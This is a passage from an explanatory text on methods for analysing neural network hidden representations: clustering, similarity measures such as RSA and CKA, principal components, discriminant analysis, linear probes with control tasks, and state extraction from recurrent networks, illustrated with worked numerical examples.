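|---|---|---|---|
| pint | (0.6, 0.2, 0.3) | 6 − 5 = +1 | 0 |
| tint | (0.4, 0.2, 0.3) | 4 − 5 = −1 | 0.20 |
| pine | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 9 − 5 = +4 | 0.97 |

The output unit is correctly on for "pint" and "pine" and off for "tint". A cluster analysis would still group "pint" with "tint", because it gives full weight to two hidden units that don't affect this output. Something similar probably happened in the real network. "Pint" and "tint" differ in one letter, so the hidden layer receives nearly the same input for both, and most of the hidden units will respond alike. The output can still be correct if the small remaining difference is in the right direction. When Bullinaria examined the output unit's weighted sums, the exceptions were on the correct side of the boundary, though often only just.

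Multidimensional scaling, which draws distances as a map, has the same limitation. It starts with points in a plane and moves them until the ranking of their distances matches the ranking in the full activation space as closely as possible. It doesn't force the data into branches, and the map of the 65 averages made some of the oddities in the tree easier to understand. The rank correlation between distances on the map and the original distances was 0.82 in two dimensions and 0.88 in three, where 1 means identical order. But the map still represents Euclidean distances, and the exceptions remained near the edge of the wrong group. Bullinaria had no more success with the exceptions when he plotted the patterns along the directions in which they varied most.

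Cluster analysis can reveal broad regularities in a hidden layer's activation patterns but miss distinctions that the network's outputs depend on. Even if two patterns are close, the network may produce different outputs for them.

### Position in activation space as meaning

Churchland's theory, usually called state-space semantics, gives position in activation space a much larger role. It treats a concept as a point or region in the space whose meaning depends on its position. Concepts with similar meanings are close together. Some psychological evidence supports this. People recognise a word faster after a related word, as one would expect if the two words' patterns are close together. They also widely agree about which things are similar, and they treat some members of a category as more typical than others, as if typical members were closer to the middle of a region.

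Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that the theory gives no way to tell when two people, or two networks, mean the same thing. Nearness is well defined within one network, but comparing positions across two networks requires their spaces to have the same axes. Each axis is the activity of one hidden unit, and different networks may have different numbers of units, none of which match. The three NETtalk networks are an example. Pairing the axes by what they represent would make the theory rely on sameness of meaning, which it was supposed to explain.

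Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that networks should be compared by the distances between their patterns, so their axes don't have to match. They presented the same inputs to both networks, computed the distance between every two hidden patterns within each network, and correlated the two sets of distances.

Suppose that a second network has three hidden units, and that its patterns for the four example words are (0.1, 0.54, 0.72) for "dog", (0.3, 0.48, 0.64) for "cat", (0.5, 0.30, 0.40) for "rock" and (0.7, 0.06, 0.08) for "eat". These patterns can't be compared unit by unit with the two-unit patterns, but all six distances between words are the same as before, including the distance of 0.22 between "dog" and "cat". The correlation is 1 because the second network has the same arrangement of points, turned to a different angle in three dimensions.

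Laakso and Cottrell trained networks on the same categorisation task with different input codes and different numbers of hidden units. The networks reached similar hidden representations by this measure, which answers the claim that networks cannot be compared without common axes. The measure also provides a way to quantify the agreement between the NETtalk trees without the extra assumptions that come with a tree.

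Fodor and Lepore also raised what they called the collateral information problem, which Francisco Calvo Garzón (2003) discussed in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*. If one person grew up with dogs and another knows them only from a bite, their "dog" patterns may have different neighbours, although both mean dogs by the word. A theory that ties meaning to position then has to distinguish differences in position that are differences in meaning from those that are only differences in belief. Churchland appealed to Laakso and Cottrell's technique here too, but a correlation of 0.9 between two sets of distances doesn't show whether the remaining differences come from meaning or belief.

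A still more basic difficulty is that the same arrangement of points could represent something else. The distances among the four words would be the same if the patterns stood for four colours or four chess positions. The experimenter can compare two networks because he or she knows which input produced each pattern and pairs the patterns accordingly. The distances can then show that the networks organise the same inputs in the same way, but something other than the distances must link the patterns to dogs and rocks. Fodor and Lepore expected a theory of meaning to determine which thoughts are true, and distances between thoughts cannot do that alone.

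### From distances to representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists who wanted to test network models against brain recordings faced a practical version of the common-axes problem, because a model's units don't correspond one-to-one with neurons or with the small volumes of tissue that a brain scanner measures. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed comparing tables of dissimilarities between response patterns, which is essentially Laakso and Cottrell's comparison extended to brains. The researcher presents the same stimuli to the brain and the model, computes how much the response patterns in each differ for every pair of stimuli, and then measures how closely the two tables agree.

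A linear decoder, which predicts a property from a weighted sum of activities, uses the patterns along only one direction. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, the full table of distances captures the information available along every such direction, provided that the noise in the responses is first made equal in all directions. This is consistent with Bullinaria's result, because the difference between "pint" and "tint" was present in the activation patterns even though a tree built on the nearest neighbours did not show it.

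In machine learning, the usual measure is now centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes as the field's de facto standard. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced it for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. In its linear form, the calculation starts by subtracting each hidden unit's average activity. It then fills a table K for the first network, in which the entry Kᵢⱼ is the sum of products of the patterns for inputs i and j, unit by unit. Table L does the same for the second network. The similarity is

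CKA = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is between 0 and 1. Rotating the activation space or multiplying all activities by the same number does not change it, so the two-unit and three-unit networks with the four words have a CKA of exactly 1.

Two systems can have a high similarity score even if they work in different ways. Suppose one network classifies pictures by the shape of the object, and another by a coloured patch in the corner. If test pictures with similar shapes also happen to have similar patches, the two networks' tables of distances will agree. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistakenly inferring similar mechanisms from similar geometry could explain contradictory findings about how closely deep networks match the primate visual system. Researchers can avoid this mistake by choosing test stimuli in which the competing features vary independently, which is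 easy for a coloured patch but hard for natural photographs.

*The topology of representational geometry* (2025) argues that ordinary representational similarity analysis also cannot capture the overall shape of a representational space, such as whether the points form a ring, because it compares the dissimilarities in the tables pair by pair.

### The same function with different patterns

The hand-built exclusive-or networks showed that networks can compute the same function with different hidden codes. Measured similarities between patterns can also change a great deal when the function does not. For example, we can add a third hidden unit to the invented two-unit network for "dog" and "cat". The new unit is off for "dog" and "rock", on for "cat" and "eat", and has outgoing weights of zero, so the network's outputs do not change. But the distance between "dog" and "cat" rises from 0.22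 to 1.02, and the nearest pair is now "dog" and "rock", at 0.57. Under either linkage rule, the tree pairs "dog" with "rock" and "cat" with "eat". The correlation between the old and new distances is only 0.24, while CKA is 0.61, so the apparent amount of change also depends on the measure. Trained networks often contain unused units, so similar cases could arise in practice.

In an early experiment with recurrent networks, David Servan-Schreiber, Axel Cleeremans and James McClelland trained networks of Elman's type on strings of symbols from a small artificial grammar, which can be drawn as a set of nodes with permitted steps between them. When the network had the minimum number of hidden units, its hidden patterns came to correspond to the nodes. With more units, it could still recognise grammatical strings perfectly using patterns that did not correspond to the nodes.

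*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that each drew a single picture. Each network received the coordinates of a point and returned its colour, so the researchers could also draw the activity of any hidden unit as a picture. Some of the networks came from a website where people had bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained other networks to produce the same images by gradient descent, the general method to which back-propagation belongs. The outputs were nearly identical, but the bred networks had orderly hidden units that coded recognisable parts and symmetries, while the trained networks had the same information scattered over many units.

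This makes it less obvious why the NETtalk networks, and those of Laakso and Cottrell, turned out so similar. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) offer a partial answer in *Not All Solutions Are Created Equal*. They studied linear networks with one hidden layer, which can be analysed exactly, and checked their conclusions with simulations of more ordinary networks. They found that networks could compute the same function with different hidden representations, and that networks with similar representations could compute different functions. Requiring a network to generalise well or tolerate noise in its inputs did not narrow the choice of representation, but requiring it to tolerate noise in its weights did, because such a network has to use task-specific representations. If training favours solutions that survive small disturbances to the weights, it will tend to produce similar patterns in different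 networks, even though the task alone does not require them.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, reported that the representations in vision models and language models become more alike as the models become more capable, and suggested that these representations are converging on a shared model of the world. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the evidence depends on how similarity is measured. Wider and deeper networks get higher similarity scores even when their representations are not meaningfully more alike.

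Bullinaria's nearly equal distances help explain why. If two networks have very many hidden units and respond at random to a small set of inputs, the patterns in each network will all be about equally far from one another. The tables K and L will then have almost the same form, and CKA will be close to 1 although the networks have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores obtained after shuffling the inputs. This removed most of the apparent convergence on measures of overall geometry, such as CKA. Significant agreement remained between vision and language models in which inputs are close neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are.

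## Directions in activation space

A direction in activation space is a list of weights, one for each hidden unit. To find where a pattern lies along it, an analyst multiplies each unit's activity by its weight and adds up the products. Statisticians call this sum a projection. Each output unit in Bullinaria's network responds only to differences along one direction, which is why a tree built from distances between patterns misplaced "pint". Any layer with more than one unit has infinitely many directions, so the main problem is deciding which ones to look at.

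### Principal components

Principal component analysis chooses directions from the patterns alone. It finds the direction along which the patterns vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The calculation starts with the covariance matrix, a table with one row and one column for each hidden unit. The entry for units i and j is

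Sᵢⱼ = Σₐ (Pᵢₐ − P̄ᵢ)(Pⱼₐ − P̄ⱼ)

Here Pᵢₐ is the activity of unit i for input a, and P̄ᵢ is the unit's average activity over all inputs. The entry is positive if the two units tend to be above average for the same inputs. Many authors also divide by the number of inputs, which does not affect the directions.

Suppose that two hidden units have the patterns (0.9, 0.7), (0.7, 0.9), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3) for four inputs. Each unit's average is 0.5, so the first unit deviates from its average by 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.4, and the second by 0.2, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.2. Multiplying and adding these deviations gives the covariance matrix:

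| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Unit 2 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions v for which

Sv = λv

Multiplying the covariance matrix by an eigenvector v scales v by a factor λ, called its eigenvalue, without changing its line of direction. For (1, 1) the result is (0.72, 0.72), so λ is 0.72. For (1, −1) it is (0.08, −0.08), so λ is 0.08. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. The total variance is 0.80, of which the first component accounts for 90% and the second for 10%.

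The last step is to project the patterns. Scaled to length 1, the two directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The pattern (0.9, 0.7) is 0.4 and 0.2 above average, so its first coordinate is 0.71 × 0.4 + 0.71 × 0.2, or 0.42, and its second is 0.71 × 0.4 − 0.71 × 0.2, or 0.14. The table also gives the total input to an output unit with weights of 10 and −10 from the two hidden units and a threshold of zero:

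| Pattern | First component | Second component | Total input to output unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.7) | 0.42 | 0.14 | +2 |
| (0.7, 0.9) | 0.42 | −0.14 | −2 |
| (0.3, 0.1) | −0.42 | 0.14 | +2 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | −0.42 | −0.14 | −2 |

An analyst who kept only the first component would see two neat clusters and lose just 10% of the variance, but the output unit uses only that 10%.

In Bullinaria's reading network, the first two principal components of the average activation patterns separated vowels, consonants and silent letters, but the exception words stayed in the wrong groups. The first three components accounted for 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, so a plot of the first two left out more than 80% of it. Reducing the hidden layer to 30 units raised the three shares to 17.4%, 11.7% and 8.6%, a total of 37.7%.

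### Directions that separate named groups

Discriminant analysis uses information that principal component analysis ignores. The analyst first names the groups, for example the patterns for words with a long "i" and those for words with a short one. The method then divides the covariance matrix into variation within groups and variation between them. The between-group part is

Bᵢⱼ = Σ n (mᵢ − P̄ᵢ)(mⱼ − P̄ⱼ)

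where the sum is over the groups, n is the number of patterns in a group and mᵢ is the group's average for unit i. For two groups, the method looks for the direction along which the ratio of B to S is largest. The ratio is 0 if the two groups have the same average position along the direction. It is 1 if each group occupies a single position of its own.

In the four-pattern example, the inputs that turn the output unit on have an average pattern of (0.6, 0.4), and the others have an average of (0.4, 0.6). These averages coincide along the first principal component, so the ratio is 0. All the variation along the second component is between the groups, so the ratio there is 1. Discriminant analysis therefore finds the direction that the output unit uses, even though the patterns vary little along it.

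Bullinaria tried the method on the two sounds of "i" and got a perfect ratio of 1.0000 with 160 patterns. He got the same ratio when he assigned those patterns to two groups at random.

If three points in a plane don't all lie on one line, then for any two of them there is a direction along which those two have the same position and the third has a different one, whatever the points stand for. More generally, if a layer has at least as many units as there are patterns, some direction will almost always separate any grouping of the patterns perfectly. The reading network had 300 hidden units, so this applies to any set of up to 300 patterns.

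With all 511 patterns for the two sounds, the ratio was 0.98 for the true groups and 0.61 for random ones. When there are more patterns than units, the expected ratio for random groups is the number of units divided by one less than the number of patterns (here 300/510, or 0.59), so the random result was close to chance. The ratio for the true groups was much higher, but the direction still failed to classify words outside the training data, including words that the network pronounced correctly.

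More data helped only partly. When Bullinaria generated 14,766 words and invented words, the ratio for the true groups fell to 0.83, but the groups overlapped substantially. He then adjusted the direction step by step until every pattern was on the correct side. But the patterns closest to the boundary were mostly not the ones for which the network's output was borderline, and the same adjustment could separate randomly assigned groups.

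The output weights in a network like this one already contain the correct direction, so the error can be measured. The discriminant was 113 degrees away from the network's own direction, and the adjusted version was 63 degrees away. With 30 hidden units, the errors were only 24 and 3 degrees, and the adjustment could no longer separate random groups. These problems therefore came mostly from the roughly 270 units that the task didn't need.

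Discriminant analysis also favours compact groups, which the network does not need to produce. Once a total input is far from the threshold, the logistic function is nearly flat, so further differences in input hardly affect the output. Along the network's own direction, the groups were completely separate even though the ratio was only 0.72.

### Linear probes

A linear probe asks the same kind of question as discriminant analysis, namely whether some weighted sum of the hidden activities separates the classes that the analyst has named. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a separate probe to each layer of a trained network. For an activation pattern h, the probe's output is

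p = softmax(Wh + b)

W has one row of weights for each class, and each row is a direction in activation space. Softmax turns the class totals into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes, only the difference between the rows matters, so the probe is equivalent to one direction and a cut-off. Training adjusts W and b to make the correct class probable but leaves the network unchanged. Unlike a discriminant, the probe is not trained to make the groups compact, but it can still use spare units.

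Alain and Bengio applied their probes to ResNet-50, an image classifier. The probe misclassified 94% of the test images after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. The error fell because the later layers held information about the image in a form that could be extracted more easily with a weighted sum. They couldn't contain more of that information than the earlier layers, because the network computes them from those layers.

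Part of the improvement may come from the probes on later blocks having more inputs, which gives them an advantage. To keep the probes small, the two researchers averaged the activity over positions in the image, which left 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six successive blocks that all gave the probe 1,024 numbers, so the number of inputs can't explain all of the improvement.

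Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at different points in a network. They warned that probes, unlike thermometers, learn, and that a probe able to fit random labels would give a meaningless reading. They also found that even untrained layers could make a probe more accurate. In a network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% as the random layers transformed the image.

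### Random tags for words

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe could learn by itself. The the study used ELMo, a language model whose activation pattern for each word depends on the rest of the sentence. The probes had to predict whether the word was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types.

For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. "Dog" might have the tag for a preposition in every sentence. Nothing in grammar predicts these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one, both in per cent:

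| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, but more than 20 points better at memorising meaningless ones. Its accuracy on real tags is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units greatly reduced the memorising with almost no loss of accuracy on real tags. Dropout, a common way to restrain probes by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably help.

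Hewitt and Liang also replaced ELMo's trained layers with untrained ones. A linear probe then got 96.3% of the real tags right, compared with 97.2% for ELMo's first layer and 96.6% for its second. Training added less than one percentage point because knowing the word is usually enough to guess its part of speech. Training helped more on the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, where accuracy rose from 79.9% without training to 89.7% with the first trained layer.

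Low selectivity on a control task may reflect the layer as much as the probe, because even a simple probe can look up a word's random tag if the layer clearly identifies the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that got 74.48% of such random tags right, and questions the assumption that the probe alone accounts for this accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activation patterns. A probe that needs many weights or many examples then gets a worse score, so there is less need for a separate control.

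### Checks on a probe

The minimum check on a probe is to test it on held-out data, which it did not see in training. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 of 1,272 probes trained on language models fitted their training examples well, but 426 of those failed on the test examples, much as Bullinaria's discriminant did on new words. The test examples also have to differ enough from the training ones. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) leaves entire types of scenario out of training. Trying every layer and reporting the best is also a form of fitting, and *Why2Speak* (2026) chooses the layer using only the training data.

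Control probes, which are trained on random labels, show what score the procedure reaches when there is nothing to find. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), they scored 50% on a two-way task, which is chance, while the real probes scored nearly 100%. But shuffling labels across examples is a less demanding control than Hewitt and Liang's, because it removes the link between a word and its tag and therefore can't detect a probe that memorises words.

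Untrained networks help address a different worry, that the property was already easy to read from the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis made a dead salmon appear to respond to photographs of people. The paper describes a similar result in BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random. From the model's activity for 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe could predict better than chance whether a sentence was positive or negative. Some of the principal components also correlated with the answer, but the analysts had tested many components in many layers, and a few such correlations will appear by luck. A stricter statistical threshold guards against these lucky correlations, while the probe's result can be put in context by reporting how much better the probe does on the trained network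 than on the random one.

That margin can be modest. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), features of three language models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, on a scale where chance is 0.5. The same procedure gave 0.60 to 0.68 for untrained versions of the models.

Nobody has settled how large a probe should be. A small probe may miss a property that the layer codes in a complicated way, while a large one can compute the property itself rather than read it from the layer. One solution is to vary the size. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of a model that controls a robot, trained probes of several widths on true and shuffled labels to see whether extra width helped more with the true ones.

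A linear probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that when a probe fails, the property may still be present in a form that the probe can't read. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, give homomorphic encryption as an extreme example. It allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so a system can compute with information that no simple probe would find. Even a successful probe shows only that information is present, and an intervention is needed to show that the network uses it.

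### Features with unequal shares of the variance

Training a probe requires labels, so the analyst must already suspect what the layer represents. Principal component analysis is useful for exploring an unfamiliar network because it can be done without labels. But the components are a good guide only if the directions with the most variance are also the ones that most affect what the network does.

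Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this with networks whose tasks they controlled completely. In the basic experiment, a network received 32 binary inputs and was trained to compute two features at separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on, the parity problem from the 1986 chapter. The remaining inputs were noise. The two features were independent, and the trained network computed both perfectly on held-out data.

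The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. They predicted every unit's activity from the value of the feature and compared the errors with the total variance:

R² = 1 − (variance left over after the prediction) / (total variance)

For a feature with two values, this is the share of the total variance that lies between the two groups of patterns. In the four-pattern example, it would be 10% for the feature that the output unit indicates.

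The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%, although the task required the network to output both. Adding activity along either feature's direction could reverse the network's output for that feature without changing its output for the other.

The difference seems to have two main causes. First, networks learn easy features first, and features learned earlier tend to take up more variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. Second, a network can compute parity through several intermediate steps, as the two exclusive-or networks did on a smaller scale, so some of the activity that serves the hard feature represents those steps rather than the feature itself. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

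A feature's frequency also affected how much of the activation variance it accounted for. A feature present in 10% of the examples accounted for less than an equally difficult one present in half of them, even though the network's outputs were perfectly accurate for both.

The bias does not always favour the easy feature. In one experiment with images, residual networks (the family that includes ResNet-50) gave more variance to shape than to colour, although they learned colour faster. Some combinations of training settings also slightly favoured the hard feature. The networks were small and the tasks artificial. All this makes it hard to correct for the bias in a network whose features nobody knows in advance.

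The activation patterns formed two clusters when plotted on their first two principal components. The clusters matched the easy feature, with no visible trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature, but it was at chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. Adding more easy features to the task pushed the hard one into even later components. Sparse autoencoders may have a similar bias, because missing a high-variance feature increases their training loss more than missing a low-variance one.

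Differences in variance affect linear probes less, because a probe can put a large weight on a direction with little variance. It can therefore find the hard feature if someone has thought to look for it, but it may detect the wrong feature if the examples are badly chosen. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden patterns to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. Similarly, if most of the sarcastic examples used to train a sarcasm probe also contain an exclamation mark, the probe may well detect punctuation instead, and held-out examples with the same flaw wouldn't reveal the error.

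Similarity measures are perhaps the most misleading. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less like one another than like networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs. Cosine distance, which ignores the length of the patterns, gave much the same result as Euclidean distance.

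Ignoring variance altogether would not help either. Lampinen and colleagues note that the two outputs of the simple network can depend on only two directions in the last hidden layer, so most of the low-variance directions are irrelevant. The network also uses the high-variance features, so an analysis that finds only these features is incomplete rather than wrong.

### Variance in language models

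*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) sums up the problem in a formula:

importance = variance × sensitivity

Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the activations change along a direction. Principal component analysis measures only variance, the other factor in a direction's importance. In the four-pattern example, the first component has most of the variance, but the output unit's sensitivity to it is zero, so its importance is zero.

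Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions held 90% of the variance in the 768-unit final layer of the small version of GPT-2, an early language model. Removing the variation along both barely hurt the model's predictions. Keeping only the 32 highest-variance directions, which held 99% of the variance, raised its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next word) from 29.3 to 269. Pushing the activity along the high-variance directions also changed the predictions less than pushing it along random ones.

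GPT-2 was an extreme case. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy tested, the variance was spread much more widely, and choosing directions by variance worked about as well as choosing them by their effect on the output. All six models needed 70% to 90% of the layer's dimensions to keep perplexity within 5% of normal, whichever way the directions were chosen.

Bullinaria's own remedy was to take the directions from the output weights. This suits the final hidden layer but not earlier ones. When Quemy kept 64 directions in a middle layer of GPT-2, choosing them by the output weights gave a perplexity of 264, compared with 130 for the principal components. Five more blocks of layers lie between that layer and the output weights, and they amplify differences that would have no effect if the output weights acted on the layer directly.

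## Hidden states that carry the past in recurrent networks

Elman's word predictor was a recurrent network, because its hidden layer also received its own previous pattern as input. In such a network, two hidden patterns that produce the same current output can still lead to different later outputs, because the difference between them can change the next hidden pattern. An analysis therefore has to cover how the patterns change over time as well as where they are in activation space.

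### The simple recurrent network

Elman's design is called the simple recurrent network. After each input, the network copies the activity of every hidden unit into a matching context unit. At the next step, the context units feed the hidden layer through ordinary trainable weights. If x(t) is the input at step t and h(t) is the hidden pattern, then

h(t) = σ(W x(t) + U h(t − 1) + b)

W holds the weights from the input units, U the weights from the context units, and b the biases. The logistic function σ applies to each hidden unit separately. Training determines what the hidden pattern keeps from earlier steps.

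Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, trained a network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from their artificial grammar. These are its hidden patterns for the start symbol B and the next three letters of one string:

| Letter | Context (previous hidden pattern) | New hidden pattern | Letters predicted next |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (0, 0, 0) | (0.01, 0.00, 0.10) | T or P |
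| T | (0.01, 0.00, 0.10) | (0.84, 0.00, 0.28) | X or S |
| X | (0.84, 0.00, 0.28) | (0.74, 0.00, 0.93) | X or S |
| X | (0.74, 0.00, 0.93) | (0.06, 0.09, 0.99) | T or V |

The last two inputs are identical, so W x(t) and b are the same for both. Only U h(t − 1) differs, and that difference changes the prediction completely. Without the context units, the network would predict all four letters both times.

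The network's memory lengthens during training. Early on, the hidden pattern for each letter keeps changing, so a copy of it is of little use as context. Once the patterns settle, the copy identifies the previous letter, and the next hidden pattern can code two letters. A copy of that pattern then lets the network code three, and so on. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues confirmed this by comparing a network's outputs with the probability of each next letter given the last few letters. As training went on, the outputs best matched probabilities based on longer and longer sequences.

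This process works best if the early information is useful at every step. In the strings PSSSP and TSSST, for example, the last letter repeats the first. The correct predictions are the same in both strings until the last S, so training makes their hidden patterns more similar, although the network needs the difference to predict the last letter. A network with 15 hidden units learned the two strings after about 10,000 passes, but the number of passes needed grew exponentially with the number of letters between the first and the last.

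In another task, each string began and ended with the same letter, with a variable sequence from a second grammar in between. The network clearly predicted the correct last letter in 75% of strings. The researchers then trained it on strings in which the first letter slightly changed the probabilities within the sequence. After this training, it predicted the last letter correctly in 100% of strings, even in test strings without those differences.

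### Elman's sentences with embedded clauses

Natural language often separates words that depend on one another. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the verb "feed" has to agree with "boys", although "Mary chases" comes between them. *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) tested whether a simple recurrent network could learn such dependencies from word order alone.

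A program generated the sentences from about two dozen words. As in his earlier study, each word had its own input unit, so nothing in the input marked plurals. Verbs agreed with their subjects. Some verbs required a direct object, some allowed one and some never took one. Clauses beginning with "who" could contain other such clauses. The network had 70 units in its main hidden layer and again had to predict the next word.

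The network failed when Elman trained it on the full mixture of sentences from the start, so he trained it in four phases, each with five passes through 10,000 sentences. The first phase had only simple sentences, and the share with embedded clauses then rose to 25%, 50% and 75%. Several next words are usually possible, so he compared the trained network's outputs with the probability of each next word in that context. The average cosine between the two was 0.85 on new sentences, where 1 would mean identical proportions. After "boys who Mary chases", the network correctly predicted a verb that agrees with "boys", even though "chases" normally needs an object after it.

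To see how the network did this, Elman computed the principal components of the hidden patterns and plotted the network's position along selected components after each word, tracing a path through activation space. He compared the paths for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". Along the second component, the two paths were apart at the first noun, stayed apart until the main verb, and then came together.

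The separation alone is weak evidence that the network learned to keep track of number because, as Servan-Schreiber and colleagues point out, even an untrained recurrent network produces different patterns after different beginnings. The timing of the separation is more convincing. In the simple sentences "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys", the difference disappeared after one more word, but in the longer pair it lasted through three more words. Both times it disappeared at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer affects any prediction, so the difference was not simply fading with time.

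The first and eleventh components showed the embedding. The subject, verb and object of a main clause traced a characteristic path. An embedded clause traced a similar path in a slightly different place, and the path of a clause embedded within that one was shifted again. Seventy components can be paired in 2,415 ways, so finding one orderly pair is not surprising in itself. Elman reports that the arrangement was the same for all sentences with the same grammatical form, but he found it by inspection and did not compare it with an untrained network.

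The network also may not have used this information. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", the depth of embedding does not affect which words can come next, but the network still gave the two embedded clauses different positions. So for sentences of this type, depth is a candidate representation with no known role in the task.

A conventional program would handle embedded clauses with a stack, a store from which it can remove only the most recently added item. For "boy who girls who dog chases see hears", it would add *singular*, *plural* and *singular* as the three subjects arrived. At each verb, it would remove the top item, and the verb would have to agree with that item, which gives "chases", "see" and "hears". Each symbol is stored separately and doesn't change while others are above it.

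Elman's network holds all the unfinished subjects in one pattern of 70 numbers, with no separate place for each, and every new word changes the whole pattern. In the trained network, the code for depth degraded after about three levels. This did more damage when one clause interrupted another, as in the example with three verbs, than when each clause came at the end of the previous one. People have similar trouble with interrupted clauses, so Elman counted gradual limits of this kind in favour of distributed codes. He compared words to the numbers entered into a combination lock. Each number changes the lock's state, and its effect depends on the numbers before it, but the open lock does not contain the numbers.

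### Extracting a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine is simpler. It has no stack, only a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and input symbol. The grammar that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues used is a finite-state machine with a start node, four intermediate nodes and an end node. Their three-unit network accepted all 20,000 grammatical strings in one test. In another, it correctly classified 130,000 random strings, only 260 of which were grammatical.

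The network's hidden patterns clustered by node, so regions of its activation space seemed to correspond to the states of a finite-state machine. The match was only approximate, because each cluster had subgroups for the different paths to the same node. With 15 hidden units, only two nodes had a single cluster each, and the patterns for the other nodes were split according to the preceding letter.

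Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned this observation into a procedure for writing down the machine. Their networks read strings of 0s and 1s and had to accept or reject each one. The extraction has four steps:

1. Cut the range of each hidden unit into q equal parts. With N units, this divides activation space into q to the power N cells.
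2. Treat the cell that contains the starting pattern as the machine's first state.
3. Feed in each symbol and record which cell the network moves to. A cell that has not come up before becomes a new state.
4. Merge any states that no continuation of the string could tell apart. This is called minimisation.

Giles and colleagues tried their method on a random grammar that they had not looked at. The three networks that learned the 1,000 training strings usually made errors on under 1% of longer strings. Extraction with different values of q gave many machines, most with over 100 states, but one with ten states came up repeatedly. They chose it because it was small and frequent, and it turned out to match exactly the grammar that had generated the strings.

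The machine therefore classified strings better than the networks it came from. This is an advantage if the aim is to discover the grammar, but it makes the machine a less accurate description of the networks, because it leaves out their errors.

### Kolen's objection

In 1994, Kolen, in *Fool's Gold*, argued that such machines could be products of the extraction method. His main argument goes as follows:

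1. Two conditions of a system are the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible sequence of future inputs. This is the standard definition in the theory of automata.
2. Extraction methods assign patterns to the same state because they are close together in activation space.
3. In some recurrent networks, patterns that start close together move apart exponentially, although all activity stays within fixed limits.
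4. In such a network, even a very small cell can contain patterns that later produce different outputs for the same inputs.
5. The extracted machine then has more than one possible next state for the same state and input, even though the network itself is fully deterministic.

One of Kolen's examples is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. The output is A if the number is in the lowest third of the range, B in the middle third and C in the highest. Starting from 0.30 and 0.31, we get:

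| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.30 (A) | 0.60 (B) | 0.20 (A) | 0.40 (B) | 0.80 (C) | 0.60 (B) |
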